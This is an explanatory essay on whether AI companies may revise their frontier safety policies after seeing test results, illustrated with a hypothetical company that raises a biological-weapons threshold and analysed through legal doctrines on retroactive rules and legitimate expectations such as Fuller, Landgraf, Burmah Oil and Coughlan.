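# Should AI companies be allowed to amend their safety commitments retroactively?

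## Frontier safety policies and what makes a change to one retroactive

A frontier safety policy is a document in which an AI company sets out which abilities of its models it would treat as dangerous, and what it will do once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy as of December 2025. The dangers these policies cover most often are help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and models that can do AI research at the level of a human expert.

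Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic has put nine versions into force, five of them in 2026. A revision becomes contentious when a company makes it after seeing its newest model's test results and the old version would have required the company to hold that model back.

### The basic form of a policy

Companies use different terms, but the basic rule in most of the policies is that if an evaluation shows that a model has capability X, the company must have safeguard Y in place before going further. An evaluation tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which duties under the policy begin. A safeguard lowers the risk from the model, for example by blocking dangerous answers with a filter or protecting the model's weights from theft (weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run).

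"Going further" can mean, for example, releasing a model or continuing to develop it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of threshold. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine contain conditions for halting a release and eight contain conditions for halting development. Anthropic loosened the link between its own thresholds and safeguards in February 2026, so the conditional now describes its policy less well.

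Few thresholds are numerical. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is a model that gives "meaningful" help to a novice trying to create a known threat, and someone has to judge whether a model's test scores show that it can do this. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, is an exception. If one of its models scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public coding test, the company must add a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations to its policy before it develops its models much further.

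### Who writes it, who judges, who amends

The company that writes a safety policy also decides whether it has complied. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how it affects a release. About once a year, Anthropic also pays an outside party to review whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

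All twelve policies provide for revision. In the revision clauses that METR collected, six companies name a person or body that must review or approve a change: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI mention updates or reviews but don't specify who approves them.

Anthropic's procedure is among the more demanding. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust generally has the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors, so not all the directors who vote on an amendment answer to shareholders or founders. However, the procedure has no waiting period. Anthropic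 promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it could publish a change and rely on it the same day.

Companies call these policies voluntary, which means that no law required the first adopters to write one, and that each company chose its policy's content and can change it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed with the British and South Korean governments to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, describes the commitments as voluntary and lets the companies' approaches "evolve", provided that they explain the changes in public.

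"Voluntary" has become a less exact description since then, because California and the European Union have attached legal duties to documents of this kind. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how it meets those duties, and described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Companies have the most freedom to change those extra practices.

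### One change on four different dates

A hypothetical company, Larch, has had a safety policy in force since 1 January. Under the policy, a model that scores 50% or more on a test of biological-weapons knowledge may go on sale only behind filters that have already withstood 100 hours of attack by outside testers. On 2 March, Larch's new model scores 56%, but the filters are not ready. On 6 March, Larch publishes a new version of the policy that raises the threshold to 60%, and on 12 March it releases the model without filters.

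The same Larch model complies with the March text of the company's policy but not with the January text. Whether Larch kept its policy therefore depends on the governing version, meaning the version used to judge a given model's compliance. A company that has not said in advance which version governs can pick the one that suits it.

Moving the amendment to other dates produces the cases that need separate names.

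| When the change comes | What Larch does | Strictly retroactive? | Change after results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | Raises the threshold from 50% to 60% on 16 February, tests on 2 March | No | No |
| After results, before release | Scores 56% on 2 March, raises the threshold to 60% on 6 March, releases on 12 March | No | Yes |
| After release | Scores 56%, releases on 12 March in breach of the 50% threshold, then on 20 March raises it to 60% for every model released since 1 January | Yes | No |
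| While models approach a higher threshold | Scores 74% in June, then on 1 July raises a second threshold from 80% to 90% | No | No, but close |

A strictly retroactive change alters whether completed conduct counts as compliant. Only the amendment of 20 March does that. The release was a breach on 12 March, but it is no longer one because the amendment applies "since 1 January". Without those words, Larch would have a looser rule for its next model, but this release would still be a breach.

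Anthropic once judged a small lapse by the rule in force at the time. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) reports that under the first version of the RSP, it finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The next version lengthened the interval to six months, but Anthropic still listed the late round as a failure to meet the old requirement.

A change after results comes when the company knows the relevant scores but has not yet made the decision they govern. The amendment of 6 March is a clear example. It does not change the status of any past act, because Larch had not yet released the model. But Larch loses the main advantage of setting the threshold early, which is that it chose 50% without knowing which model that would stop. A company can also learn from results that its threshold was wrong. Larch's testers may have found that a model scoring 56% still fails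 at the one laboratory step that matters, in which case keeping the 50% threshold would protect nobody. An outsider who sees only the two versions of the policy and the score can't tell whether Larch changed the threshold for this reason or because it was impatient to release the model.

An amendment like the one of 16 February is usually innocent. But companies commonly test models during training as well as before release, and a company that has seen a half-trained model score 48% has a fair idea of how the finished model will score. An amendment should therefore count as made "before testing" only if it comes before any test that bears on the model in question.

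The July amendment is harder to classify. Suppose that at 80% Larch must stop training until it can protect the weights from a foreign intelligence service. No model has reached 80%, so the June score of 74% triggers nothing under the old text or the new one, and the change is formally forward-looking. But if Larch expects its next model to pass 80% by autumn, it knows nearly as much as it did in March and has the same reason to want the threshold moved. How closely the amendment resembles one made after the results are known depends on how near Larch's models are to the threshold and how predictable the next score is.

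One amendment can also fall into two categories. According to METR, a model that reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold needs security controls during development as well as safeguards before release. If Larch had a similar rule, it would have had to secure the weights from 2 March, the day of the 56% score. Applying the 60% threshold to the whole month would then be strictly retroactive for the four days when Larch left the weights unprotected, but for the release it would be a change after results.

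### Direction, object and form

Whether a change is objectionable depends on whether it loosens or tightens the policy, as well as on its timing. If Larch had lowered its threshold to 40% on 6 March, few people would complain, although the timing would be the same. Legal objections to retroactive rules are mostly meant to protect the people who must obey a rule from those who make it. An AI company both makes and obeys its own safety policy, so tightening the policy retroactively mainly hurts the company, while the harm from loosening it falls on others. Some amendments do both, such as one that raises the threshold but requires stronger filters above it. Whether such an amendment loosens or tightens the policy overall depends on which models the company is about to release.

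Larch could also have left the threshold alone and changed the safeguard. If the new version requires 20 hours of outside attack instead of 100, the model still counts as dangerous at 56% and is still released on 12 March. The two changes need different evidence. Biologists would have to judge whether the capability is less dangerous than the company thought, which would justify a higher threshold, and people who break filters would have to judge whether less protection is enough. Larch could also change the test, since harder questions can lower the model's score from 56% to 41%. Magic's policy, in the passages METR quotes, allows for both a higher threshold and different benchmarks. The higher threshold depends on public evidence that models above the current one are safe to spread freely, and requires board approval with advice from outside experts. This is an escape clause, a term written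 in advance that allows a company to relax a commitment under stated conditions.

Finally, a company can reinterpret a text instead of amending it, which can be harder to detect and more retroactive in its effect. Suppose Larch ran its test five times, with a best score of 56% and an average of 48%. The policy's wording is "scores 50% or more", which could refer to either figure. On 6 March Larch decides that it always meant the average. There is no new version to announce, and the decision may need less authority than an amendment. At Anthropic, changes to the text go to the board, whereas the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include judgment calls on interpretation. A reinterpretation also applies to past releases without any clause to that effect. If "score" always meant the average, then every earlier release that passed on its average was compliant all along, including any that looked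 like a breach at the time.

### Who relies on a policy

Some employees join or stay at a company partly because of its promises, and employees are often the only people who can notice a breach. Anthropic lets staff report suspected noncompliance anonymously, and OpenAI has a channel for concerns about violations of its framework. Assessing such a report requires a fixed text to compare the company's conduct with. A Larch employee who warned on 5 March that the planned release would break the policy would have been right, but the same warning two days later would have been wrong under the amended policy.

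Customers build products on the models and inherit some of their risks. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, lists customers before partners, government agencies and the wider public among those it is accountable to. A hospital group that chose Larch's model in January because of the filters would want to hear about the change before 12 March, because a notice published that day would leave it no time to choose another supplier.

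Governments use the policies in deciding how much to regulate. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes reactions to the commitments made at the Seoul summit. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments helped to lay a foundation for domestic regulation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said that regulation would have to accompany them. A legislature that forgoes regulation in return for companies' promise to stop at a threshold cannot quickly regulate if the threshold moves.

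Rival companies rely directly on each other's policies. Under a rule that METR quotes from G42, G42 presumes that its model is below the threshold if it does worse on the relevant public benchmarks than another developer's model that has tested definitively below it. A firm with a similar rule and a model at 54% could skip its in-depth tests because of Larch's release, if it accepted Larch's new threshold. Other rivals may watch a competitor's promises to judge whether they will lose the market by being cautious.

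The public is in the weakest position, with no contract and no access to the full results, though it would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, said in the same press release that he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. To judge that, people need to see what changed and when. For its recent amendments, Anthropic (2026) publishes redlines, which mark every change from the previous version. A redline of Larch's policy would show that 50% was replaced with 60% on 6 March, but not that Larch had known the score since 2 March.

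## What the law holds against retroactive rules

Lawyers distrusted retroactive rules long before modern constitutions banned some of them. The Codex of Justinian, a sixth-century collection of Roman law, includes a rule that laws apply to future cases and not to past acts, unless the lawmaker has expressly provided for pending cases. According to *The Moral Rule Against Retroactivity*, an essay on the legal blog Ius et Iustitium, Pope Gregory IX repeated this rule word for word for the medieval church. Modern courts similarly presume that a new rule applies only from now on, unless a lawmaker with the power to make it retroactive clearly does so.

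No court would apply that presumption to Larch's 20 March announcement that its 12 March release had complied after all, because Larch's policy is not a statute. But judges and philosophers have had to work out when and why it is wrong to change a rule after the fact, and some of their answers apply to policies like Larch's.

### Fuller and Raz on rules that can guide conduct

In *The Morality of Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1969) imagined a king, Rex, who tries to reform his country's legal system and fails in eight ways. Rex first decides each dispute as it comes, without rules, and later writes a code but keeps it secret. Then, reasoning that hindsight is easier than foresight, he announces that at the start of each year he will settle all the disputes of the year before. His subjects reply that they need to know the rules before they act.

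Each failure corresponds to a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) lists the principles: rules should be general, public, prospective, coherent, clear, stable and practicable, and officials should act according to the rules they have declared. Fuller thought that a ruler who failed completely in any one of these respects would have no legal system at all, rather than a bad one.

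According to Fuller, retroactive rules do two kinds of damage. Nobody can obey a rule before it exists, so a retroactive rule can't guide anyone. It also weakens ordinary rules, because people who have watched one rule change after the fact have less reason to rely on the next. After 20 March, Larch's customers and rivals would have less reason to rely on the new 60% threshold for future models, because the old threshold was also meant to bind future models and was changed retroactively.

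Fuller accepted some retroactive laws. His example of abuse was the law Germany passed after Hitler had Ernst Röhm and many others killed in 1934, which retroactively made the killings lawful. For the opposite case, he imagined a law under which a marriage is valid only if the certificate carries an official stamp. The state's printing press breaks down, so nobody can get the stamps, and couples who have never heard of the law go on marrying. The legislature later validates their marriages. Like the German law, this one is retroactive, but it repairs the state's own failure to publicise the stamp rule and make it possible to obey. Fuller regarded retroactivity in such cases as an indispensable "curative measure", as quoted in Ius et Iustitium.

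Both laws relieved people of the consequences of an earlier rule, but the German law protected those who controlled the lawmaking and harmed the dead and their families, while the marriage law helped ordinary couples and harmed nobody. So for Fuller, a retroactive change was not acceptable merely because it loosened a rule. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) also objected to the habitual use of such changes, refusing to apply the word "law" to a dictatorship that, among other things, "habitually cures its legal irregularities, even the grossest, by retroactive statutes".

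In a 1977 essay, Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher at Oxford, derived most of Fuller's list from the idea that people can obey the law only if it can guide their behaviour. Law can't do that if it is secret, unintelligible, constantly changing or retroactive. Raz compared the ability to guide behaviour to the sharpness of a knife, which is useful for both good and bad purposes, so a legal system can guide people effectively towards bad ends. Raz's argument therefore can't show whether 50% was the right threshold for Larch, since a policy with a reckless threshold of 95% could be clear, public and prospective.

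Raz also accepted that governments issue many particular rules, provided that "open and relatively stable general rules" govern how they do so. By that standard, Larch could change its threshold fairly often if its published procedure for changing it stayed the same.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that laws guide citizens' conduct and also direct how officials respond when citizens disobey. A retroactive law comes too late to guide the citizen, but it can still direct the official. Similarly, Larch's amendment of 20 March could not affect what its staff did on 12 March, so it can only serve as an instruction to whoever reviews the release to find no breach.

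### How courts decide whether a rule is retroactive

American courts use a test from the Supreme Court's 1994 decision in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products*. Barbara Landgraf had sued her employer over harassment by a colleague, and the law at the time gave her no damages. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which let victims of intentional discrimination claim damages and have a jury hear the case. She asked the courts to apply the new law to her case.

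The Supreme Court held that a rule is retroactive if it "attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment". A rule can do this by impairing rights that a party had when he acted, increasing his liability for past conduct, or imposing new duties on completed transactions. A rule with any of these effects does not govern past events unless Congress clearly said so. A rule is not retroactive merely because it disappoints expectations or because a judge applies it in a case about earlier conduct.

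The court then went through the 1991 Act provision by provision. A right to a jury could normally apply in any later trial, because it changes how a court hears a dispute and not what the employer should have done. But Landgraf lost because damages would have been a new liability for past conduct, even though harassment was already illegal and the employer could hardly say it had relied on being allowed to tolerate it.

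The rule is stricter for government agencies. In 1981 the U.S. health department changed a formula for paying hospitals without first inviting public comment, and a court struck the change down for that reason. In 1984 the department followed the proper procedure, reissued the same formula with effect from July 1981, and told seven hospitals to return more than $2 million. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the department in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988). An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and it can make retroactive rules only if Congress expressly authorizes them.

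Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but wrote separately to distinguish two things that people call retroactive. One is changing what the law was in the past, as the health department had done. The other, which he called "secondary" retroactivity, is changing the law for the future in a way that affects things people have already done. For example, a new tax on future income from certain trusts makes existing trusts less attractive, but it does not alter what anyone owed last year. Agencies may make such rules unless the effect is unreasonable, as when a new rule makes worthless a large investment that someone made in reliance on the old one.

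German constitutional law makes much the same distinction between true and apparent retroactivity. A truly retroactive law changes the legal consequences of something already finished, such as the tax for a year that has ended. The Federal Constitutional Court forbids this in principle, with narrow exceptions, for example where the old law was so confused that nobody could reasonably have relied on it. An apparently retroactive law applies only to the future but affects a situation that began earlier and is still going on. The court generally allows such a law unless people's trust in the old rule outweighs the reasons for the change.

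This balancing can lead the court to uphold only part of a law. In 2010 it considered a 1999 law that raised from two years to ten how long people had to own land before they could sell it free of income tax. It upheld the longer period for future gains but not for gains that owners could have taken tax-free before the law came in. The EU's Court of Justice follows a similar approach. In *Racke* (1979) it held that a measure normally can't take effect before its publication, except where its purpose requires this and the authorities respect the legitimate expectations of the people concerned.

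By these standards, Larch's amendment of 20 March is truly retroactive, and the one of 6 March is at most apparently retroactive. Courts are lenient towards apparent retroactivity because a government could hardly reform anything if everyone who had made plans under the old rules could hold it to them. AI companies can fairly make the same argument, since they are setting thresholds for a technology they do not yet understand well.

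### When a retroactive change is acceptable

Procedural changes are the easiest exception, as the jury provision in *Landgraf* illustrates. In a safety policy, though, it can be hard to tell procedure from substance. If Larch moved the job of signing its risk reports from one manager to another, nobody would complain that the change affected a model already in testing. The requirement that filters first withstand 100 hours of attack also looks procedural, but it gives the public some assurance that the filters work.

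A new text that only spells out what the old one already meant can apply to past conduct, because it does not change the status of that conduct. Rule-makers can abuse this exception by calling a change a clarification, so American courts look at whether the old text was really ambiguous and whether the rule-maker had read it the same way before. In *Bowen*, the health department tried to present its 1984 rule as a type of "corrective adjustment" that the Medicare statute already allowed. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that the department had argued for a much narrower reading in earlier cases, and refused to defer to "an agency's convenient litigating position". The same two checks are useful for the threshold changes that Anthropic described as clarifications in 2026.

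Fuller used his marriage stamps example to illustrate the correction of errors, and legislatures have passed laws much like the one he imagined. In 1860 Maryland validated existing marriages between certain relatives, and its courts upheld the law. The notes on the state constitution in the Maryland State Archives also describe a limit. If a landowner signs a deed with a formal defect and dies, and the legislature then passes an act to cure such defects, the deed becomes valid against his heirs. But his widow keeps her dower, a widow's share in her husband's land, because it became hers before the act. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Curative Acts* states the general principle that such laws are constitutional if they do not deprive third parties of vested rights.

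A government may also forgive a penalty owed to it. In *Gibson v. Hibbard* (1865), Congress had penalised people who failed to put revenue stamps on commercial documents, then let them add the stamps late. The court saw no interference with private rights, since the government was waiving a penalty it had created to protect its own revenue.

It is less clear that a rule-maker should be able to fix its own breach of procedure retroactively. The health department argued in *Bowen* that hospitals had known about the formula since 1981, so reissuing it surprised nobody. Scalia replied that he would not allow this kind of fix even if he were designing the system himself. An agency that could always reissue an invalid rule with effect from the original date would have no reason to consult the public. Congress has since written a narrower exception into the Medicare statute. As the law firm Akin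 Gump explains, the department may apply a substantive change retroactively only if it makes one of two specified findings, one of which is that failing to do so would be contrary to the public interest. Larch's policy could contain a similar clause that requires someone outside the company to make the finding.

The exception closest to what Larch did on 20 March is the one for milder penalties, and legal systems disagree about it. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a defendant gets the benefit of a lighter penalty introduced after the offence. The common law went further. As the court recalled in *Landgraf*, once a legislature repealed a penalty, nobody could suffer it for an earlier act. Congress reversed that rule for federal statutes, so a person who broke the old law remains liable unless the repealing act expressly provides otherwise.

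This kind of leniency protects individuals from being punished for something the state now considers less serious. That reason for leniency is weak when the offender is the one who repealed the rule. Anthropic followed something closer to Congress's rule when it listed a late round of evaluations as a failure, even though it had since lengthened the interval between evaluations.

### Burmah Oil and the War Damage Act

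In most of these cases, a government burdened other people. The British government's dispute with the Burmah Oil Company is closer to an AI company's situation, because the government changed the law to escape its own liability.

During the Second World War, a British general ordered the destruction of Burmah Oil's installations near Rangoon, the day before the Japanese army occupied the city, so that Japan could not use them. The company sued the Crown, and in *Burmah Oil Company (Burma Trading) Limited v Lord Advocate*, decided on 21 April 1964, the House of Lords held that the Crown had acted lawfully but had to pay compensation. The House distinguished this deliberate destruction from damage in the course of battle, for which the Crown owed nothing.

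The next year, the UK Parliament's *War Damage Act 1965* abolished the right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully destroys in war, "whether before or after the passing of this Act". *Robert Dickson reveals how retrospective legislation arose from the Burma conflict* reports that a further clause required the courts to dismiss any claims already under way. The Act was plainly retroactive under the *Landgraf* test, because it removed a right that the company, according to the Lords' ruling, had held since the day of the demolition.

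Viscount Dilhorne, who had been Lord Chancellor in the previous government, defended the change in the UK Parliament's debate on the *War Damage Bill*. Until 1964, he said, no court had ever awarded such compensation as of right, and lawyers generally believed that the right did not exist, so the Bill would make the law what they had thought it was. He accepted a principle from *Phillips v Eyre*, a Victorian case, that a retrospective law should not alter transactions that people had carried out "upon the faith of the then existing law". But he argued that nobody had blown up the installations, or allowed it, in the belief that the Crown would have to pay.

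Dilhorne cited a precedent that he thought wholly justified. In 1954 it emerged that the Post Office had for years charged for radio licences without making the regulations needed to authorise the charges. Parliament validated them retroactively, which spared the Post Office many millions of pounds in refunds.

He also appealed to fairness between the victims. In 1949 the government had divided £10 million among European businesses with losses in Burma, and Burmah Oil had received about £4.75 million of it. Full compensation would have left the company far better off than others whose property the Japanese army or stray shells had destroyed.

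Dilhorne's last argument was about timing. In 1962, while the case was still in the courts, the government had written to warn the company that it would legislate if it lost. Dilhorne thought it would have been "absolutely indefensible" to let the litigation run, say nothing, and change the law only after a defeat. The letter counts in the government's favour, since the company had notice before either side knew the result. But a party that says it will rewrite a rule if it loses has made only a weak commitment to that rule. Larch's commitment would have been similarly weak if it had announced in January that it would stop at 50% unless one of its models scored more.

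Opponents did not dispute most of these facts. The UK Parliament's *War Damage Bill* records that, during the debate, the Lord Chancellor conceded that retrospective legislation was wrong in general but asked for an exception. A critic feared that foreign governments would use the precedent as an excuse to seize British property without proper payment.

Dilhorne had the stronger argument on reliance. The company would have lost its installations whatever it believed about the law, and it had established only a point of principle, with several of the Crown's defences still undecided. The Act is still troubling because the debtor's own ministers proposed to cancel the debt after the highest court had ruled against them. But they at least had to persuade Parliament, in public and against organised opposition, whereas an AI company that amends its safety policy needs at most the agreement of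 its own board.

### Which objection fits a company that loosens its own policy

Larch's amendment of 20 March would pass the three-question test from *Landgraf* if the test were applied literally. The amendment increases nobody's liability, imposes no new duties, and impairs no rights unless a customer had a contract that promised the filters. The presumption against retroactivity protects people from new burdens, and Larch has relieved itself of an existing one. Other people now face more risk, but that does not in itself impair a legal right. Fuller's treatment of the 1934 law and the Maryland rule about the widow's dower are more relevant, because both depend on who is harmed when someone else is relieved of a burden.

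Another old principle, that nobody should be judge in his own cause, fits better. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a Lord Chancellor's ruling in favour of a canal company because he owned shares in it, although nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. A company that decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold has a far larger stake in the answer. The principle applies most directly when a company judges its own compliance or reinterprets the text of its commitments. It is harder to apply to amendments, which resemble legislation, because legislators often vote on matters that affect them. But legislators who cut their own taxes also cut other people's, and voters can remove them. When Larch raises its threshold, it keeps the revenue from an earlier release, while people outside the company bear most of the added risk and have no vote on the change.

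Fuller's demand that official action match declared rules is the one that best fits the amendment of 20 March. The release broke Larch's declared policy, and amending the policy later doesn't change that. The amendment only makes the breach harder for outsiders to see. Larch can't avoid the objection by saying it was free to amend. Fuller rejected the idea that whoever has the power to make rules cannot violate legality, in a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2011).

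The amendment of 6 March is harder to criticise on this ground, because the release six days later matched the policy then in force. A single amendment may be an honest correction. If Larch moves the threshold every time a model reaches it, however, the declared rule does not describe its conduct, and in practice it stops only when it prefers to. One amendment cannot establish such a pattern. The main problem with a single change made after results is therefore that Larch judged its own case, with no independent check on its reason for the new threshold.

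### The reply that a policy is not law

A company could answer that a safety policy is not a legal code. No law required Larch to write down a threshold, and a competitor that never wrote one could release the same model without breaking any promise. If companies are accused of lawlessness when they amend their policies, they will publish vaguer ones or none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Fuller himself distinguished law from "managerial direction", in which someone in charge gives instructions to get a job done. A manager who changes her mind about how to run a laboratory wrongs nobody, and much of a safety policy consists of instructions of this kind.

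Fuller's account of duty also gives Larch some support. In *The Morality of Law* he argued that people most readily understand and accept a duty when the parties have created it by agreement, when each gives something of roughly equal value, and when their positions could one day be reversed. Larch's policy meets none of these conditions for the public, which did not agree to it, gave nothing in exchange, and will never owe Larch a safety threshold.

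The reply refutes the view that the presumption against retroactivity binds companies as it binds agencies. It also justifies giving companies more freedom to revise their policies than a government has, at least where no statute attaches duties to the policy. But it doesn't justify saying that a release complied when it did not, which is false whether the rule was a law, a contract or an informal office rule. The reply is also weak for a company that published its policy in order to be believed. Outsiders can't rely on a manager's private instructions, but Larch told customers, staff and governments what it would do and let them act on it.

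Fuller thought that even a government's unwritten practice could bind it in this way. In a passage quoted by the economics blogger DBx (2021), he wrote that the rule of law requires a government to respect the "justified expectations" its conduct creates, including in situations that no announced rule covers. English courts enforce a version of this idea against public bodies under the doctrine of legitimate expectations. They give more weight to what was promised, and to how many people, than to whether the new policy is retroactive.

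## When a public body may break its promise: the Coughlan case

A legitimate expectation is one that a public authority creates by a promise or a regular practice, and that a court will protect. The leading English case, Coughlan, is about the closure of a nursing home.

A car accident in 1971 left Pamela Coughlan paralysed from the waist down, and she lived for years in Newcourt Hospital in Devon. In 1993 the local health authority wanted to close Newcourt and move her and seven other patients to Mardon House, an NHS home in Exeter. According to Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan*, the patients were assured that Mardon House would be their "home for life". Five years later the authority's successor, North and East Devon, decided to close Mardon House.

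The authority's main reason for the closure was the high cost of running Mardon House, which it said left less money for other patients. It had also decided that Coughlan no longer qualified for long-term NHS care, so she would have to move to council accommodation and might have to pay for it. She challenged the closure. The Independent's *Victim used life savings to fight case* reported that she spent her savings on the litigation before she received legal aid.

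The Court of Appeal ruled for Coughlan in July 1999. The authority had known about the promise and considered it before deciding, which would normally have been enough. But Lord Woolf, speaking for the court, held that judges had to decide for themselves whether breaking this promise was fair. The promise was very important to Coughlan, the authority had made it to only a few people, and keeping it would probably cost the authority only money. The authority also had not offered her an equivalent place to live. The court therefore called the closure an abuse of power, meaning that the authority had used a power it really had, but too unfairly for the decision to stand. In English law the phrase does not imply corruption or bad faith.

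The court left open whether the authority could close Mardon House if it offered Coughlan a reasonably equivalent home and then made a new decision.

### Three kinds of expectation

Lord Woolf divided the cases into three categories, according to how closely a court examines the authority's decision.

Sometimes an authority need only consider its earlier policy before changing it. A court will then intervene only if no reasonable authority could have made the new decision. Lord Woolf's examples were changes to the rules on early release from prison. In one, *In re Findlay* (1985), the Home Secretary tightened parole for certain serious offenders, including some who had expected to be released soon. The House of Lords held that a prisoner could expect only that the Home Secretary would consider his case individually under whatever lawful policy was in force.

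An authority may instead lead people to expect a say before it decides. In *Attorney General of Hong Kong v Ng Yuen Shiu* (1983), the government had announced that it would interview illegal immigrants from Macau and treat each case on its merits. It then ordered Ng's removal without letting him explain why he should stay. The Privy Council, which hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, set the order aside and held that he could not be removed until he had a proper chance to speak. In cases like this, the court itself judges whether the authority had a good enough reason to skip the promised step.

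In the remaining category, the authority has promised an actual benefit, such as Coughlan's home. The court weighs fairness to the person against any overriding public interest in the change, and can require the authority to keep its promise.

Lord Justice Laws said soon afterwards that the categories were "not hermetically sealed", and that how closely a court reviewed a decision would depend on the facts. He thought the small number of people affected had been the key to *Coughlan*.

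### A fair procedure or the promised result

A court that protects only procedure does not tell the authority what to decide, so Ng could have had his interview and still been deported. Protecting the promised result goes much further, because judges may then stop an elected government or a health service from spending money where it thinks best.

Procedural protection can still be demanding. Legal Action Group notes that the court in *Coughlan* also held that an authority which consults voluntarily must do it properly. It must consult while its plans are still open to change, give enough information and time for a useful response, and take the responses seriously. Larch could not meet that standard if it invited comments on its 60% threshold on 6 March but had already fixed the release for 12 March.

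It isn't always clear whether someone is asking for procedural or substantive protection. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Finucane* (2019) describes legitimate expectation as sitting uncomfortably across the line between the two. A public inquiry is a procedure, but when the government has promised a widow an inquiry, it is also the substance of the promise. Similarly, Larch's rule that outside testers must attack its filters for 100 hours sets a step before release, but the testing is also much of the protection that the public gets.

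### What counts as a promise, and who has to prove what

Later courts have been stricter about whether a public body made a promise at all. A claimant must show a promise that was "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", a test from a 1989 tax case. In 2002, long-term mental health patients lost a challenge to the closure of their hospital, in which they argued that they too had been promised a home for life. Legal Action Group's *R (C, M, P, HM) v Brent, Kensington and Chelsea and Westminster* explains that a disputed promise of this kind needs clear evidence, especially when the building is a hospital, whose main purpose is treatment.

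Keeping a policy in force for a long time does not usually amount to a promise to keep it in the future. In *Bhatt Murphy* (2008), the Home Office had abruptly ended a discretionary scheme that compensated victims of miscarriages of justice, and a challenge to that decision failed. Lord Justice Sedley, who had sat in *Coughlan*, said that someone who benefits from a policy can have two substantive expectations, that the authority will apply the policy fairly while it lasts and that it will not change the policy in a way that unfairly defeats reliance already placed on it.

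A case from Trinidad gives the fullest account of what happens after a claimant has proved a promise. Minibus operators in Port of Spain ran their own taxi stand on a public road, and in 1995 the government wanted them to move to land owned by the state bus company, their competitor. They agreed after a minister assured them that the bus company would not control or manage them. Two years later the government made regulations that put the bus company in charge of the site and let it charge the operators for using the site and decide who was fit to have a permit.

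The Privy Council ruled for the operators by a majority. In *Francis Paponette and others v The Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago*, Sir John Dyson (2010) held that once claimants have proved a clear promise, the authority must prove that an overriding public interest justified breaking it. Often only the authority knows why it went back on its word. The government had produced no evidence of why it made the regulations, but its lawyer suggested that the court could infer a good reason from the change of policy itself. Dyson answered that this would destroy the doctrine, since the same inference could then excuse every broken promise.

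Dyson added that an authority with good reasons for a new rule must still take into account that the rule would break a promise. He also read the minister's words as the operators would reasonably have understood them. Nobody had expressly promised that there would be no fees, but people who had always managed their own stand would not have expected to pay a rival each time they drove out.

Lord Brown dissented. The operators had waited about seven years after the regulations to sue, and had never complained that the government also failed to build them a promised walkway. He doubted that anyone had understood the assurances as a lasting commitment, and he saw nothing abusive in a reasonable charge. He also quoted an academic criticism that the doctrine was little more than "palm-tree justice", or decisions based on a judge's own sense of what is fair. That criticism has some force, because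 judges applying *Coughlan* know which factors to weigh but not how much weight to give each one. An authority may therefore not know whether its promise binds it until a court has ruled.

Claimants probably don't have to show that they relied on a promise and suffered as a result. Reliance strengthens a claim, as it did for the minibus operators, but in 2019 Lord Kerr said in the UK Supreme Court that he would not have required it if he had needed to decide the point. He reasoned that it would be bad administration to let authorities drop their undertakings "at whim" just because nobody can show a tangible loss. This matters for safety promises because the people they protect may never have heard of them.

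### Promises about high policy

Courts give governments much more room to break a promise when it concerns national policy. Lord Justice Laws called this the "macro-political field" and said judges there should more readily accept that a new view of the public interest outweighs the expectations people formed under the old one.

Between the mid-1960s and 1973 Britain removed the people of the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, to make way for an American military base. In 2000 a court struck down the order that kept them out. The Foreign Secretary, Robin Cook, accepted the ruling, announced new rules allowing them back to the outer islands, and said that work on a resettlement study would continue. According to Irish Legal News' *UKSC*, a report on a later stage of the litigation, the study concluded in 2002 that long-term settlement would be prohibitively expensive and life there precarious.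 In 2004 the government banned residence again.

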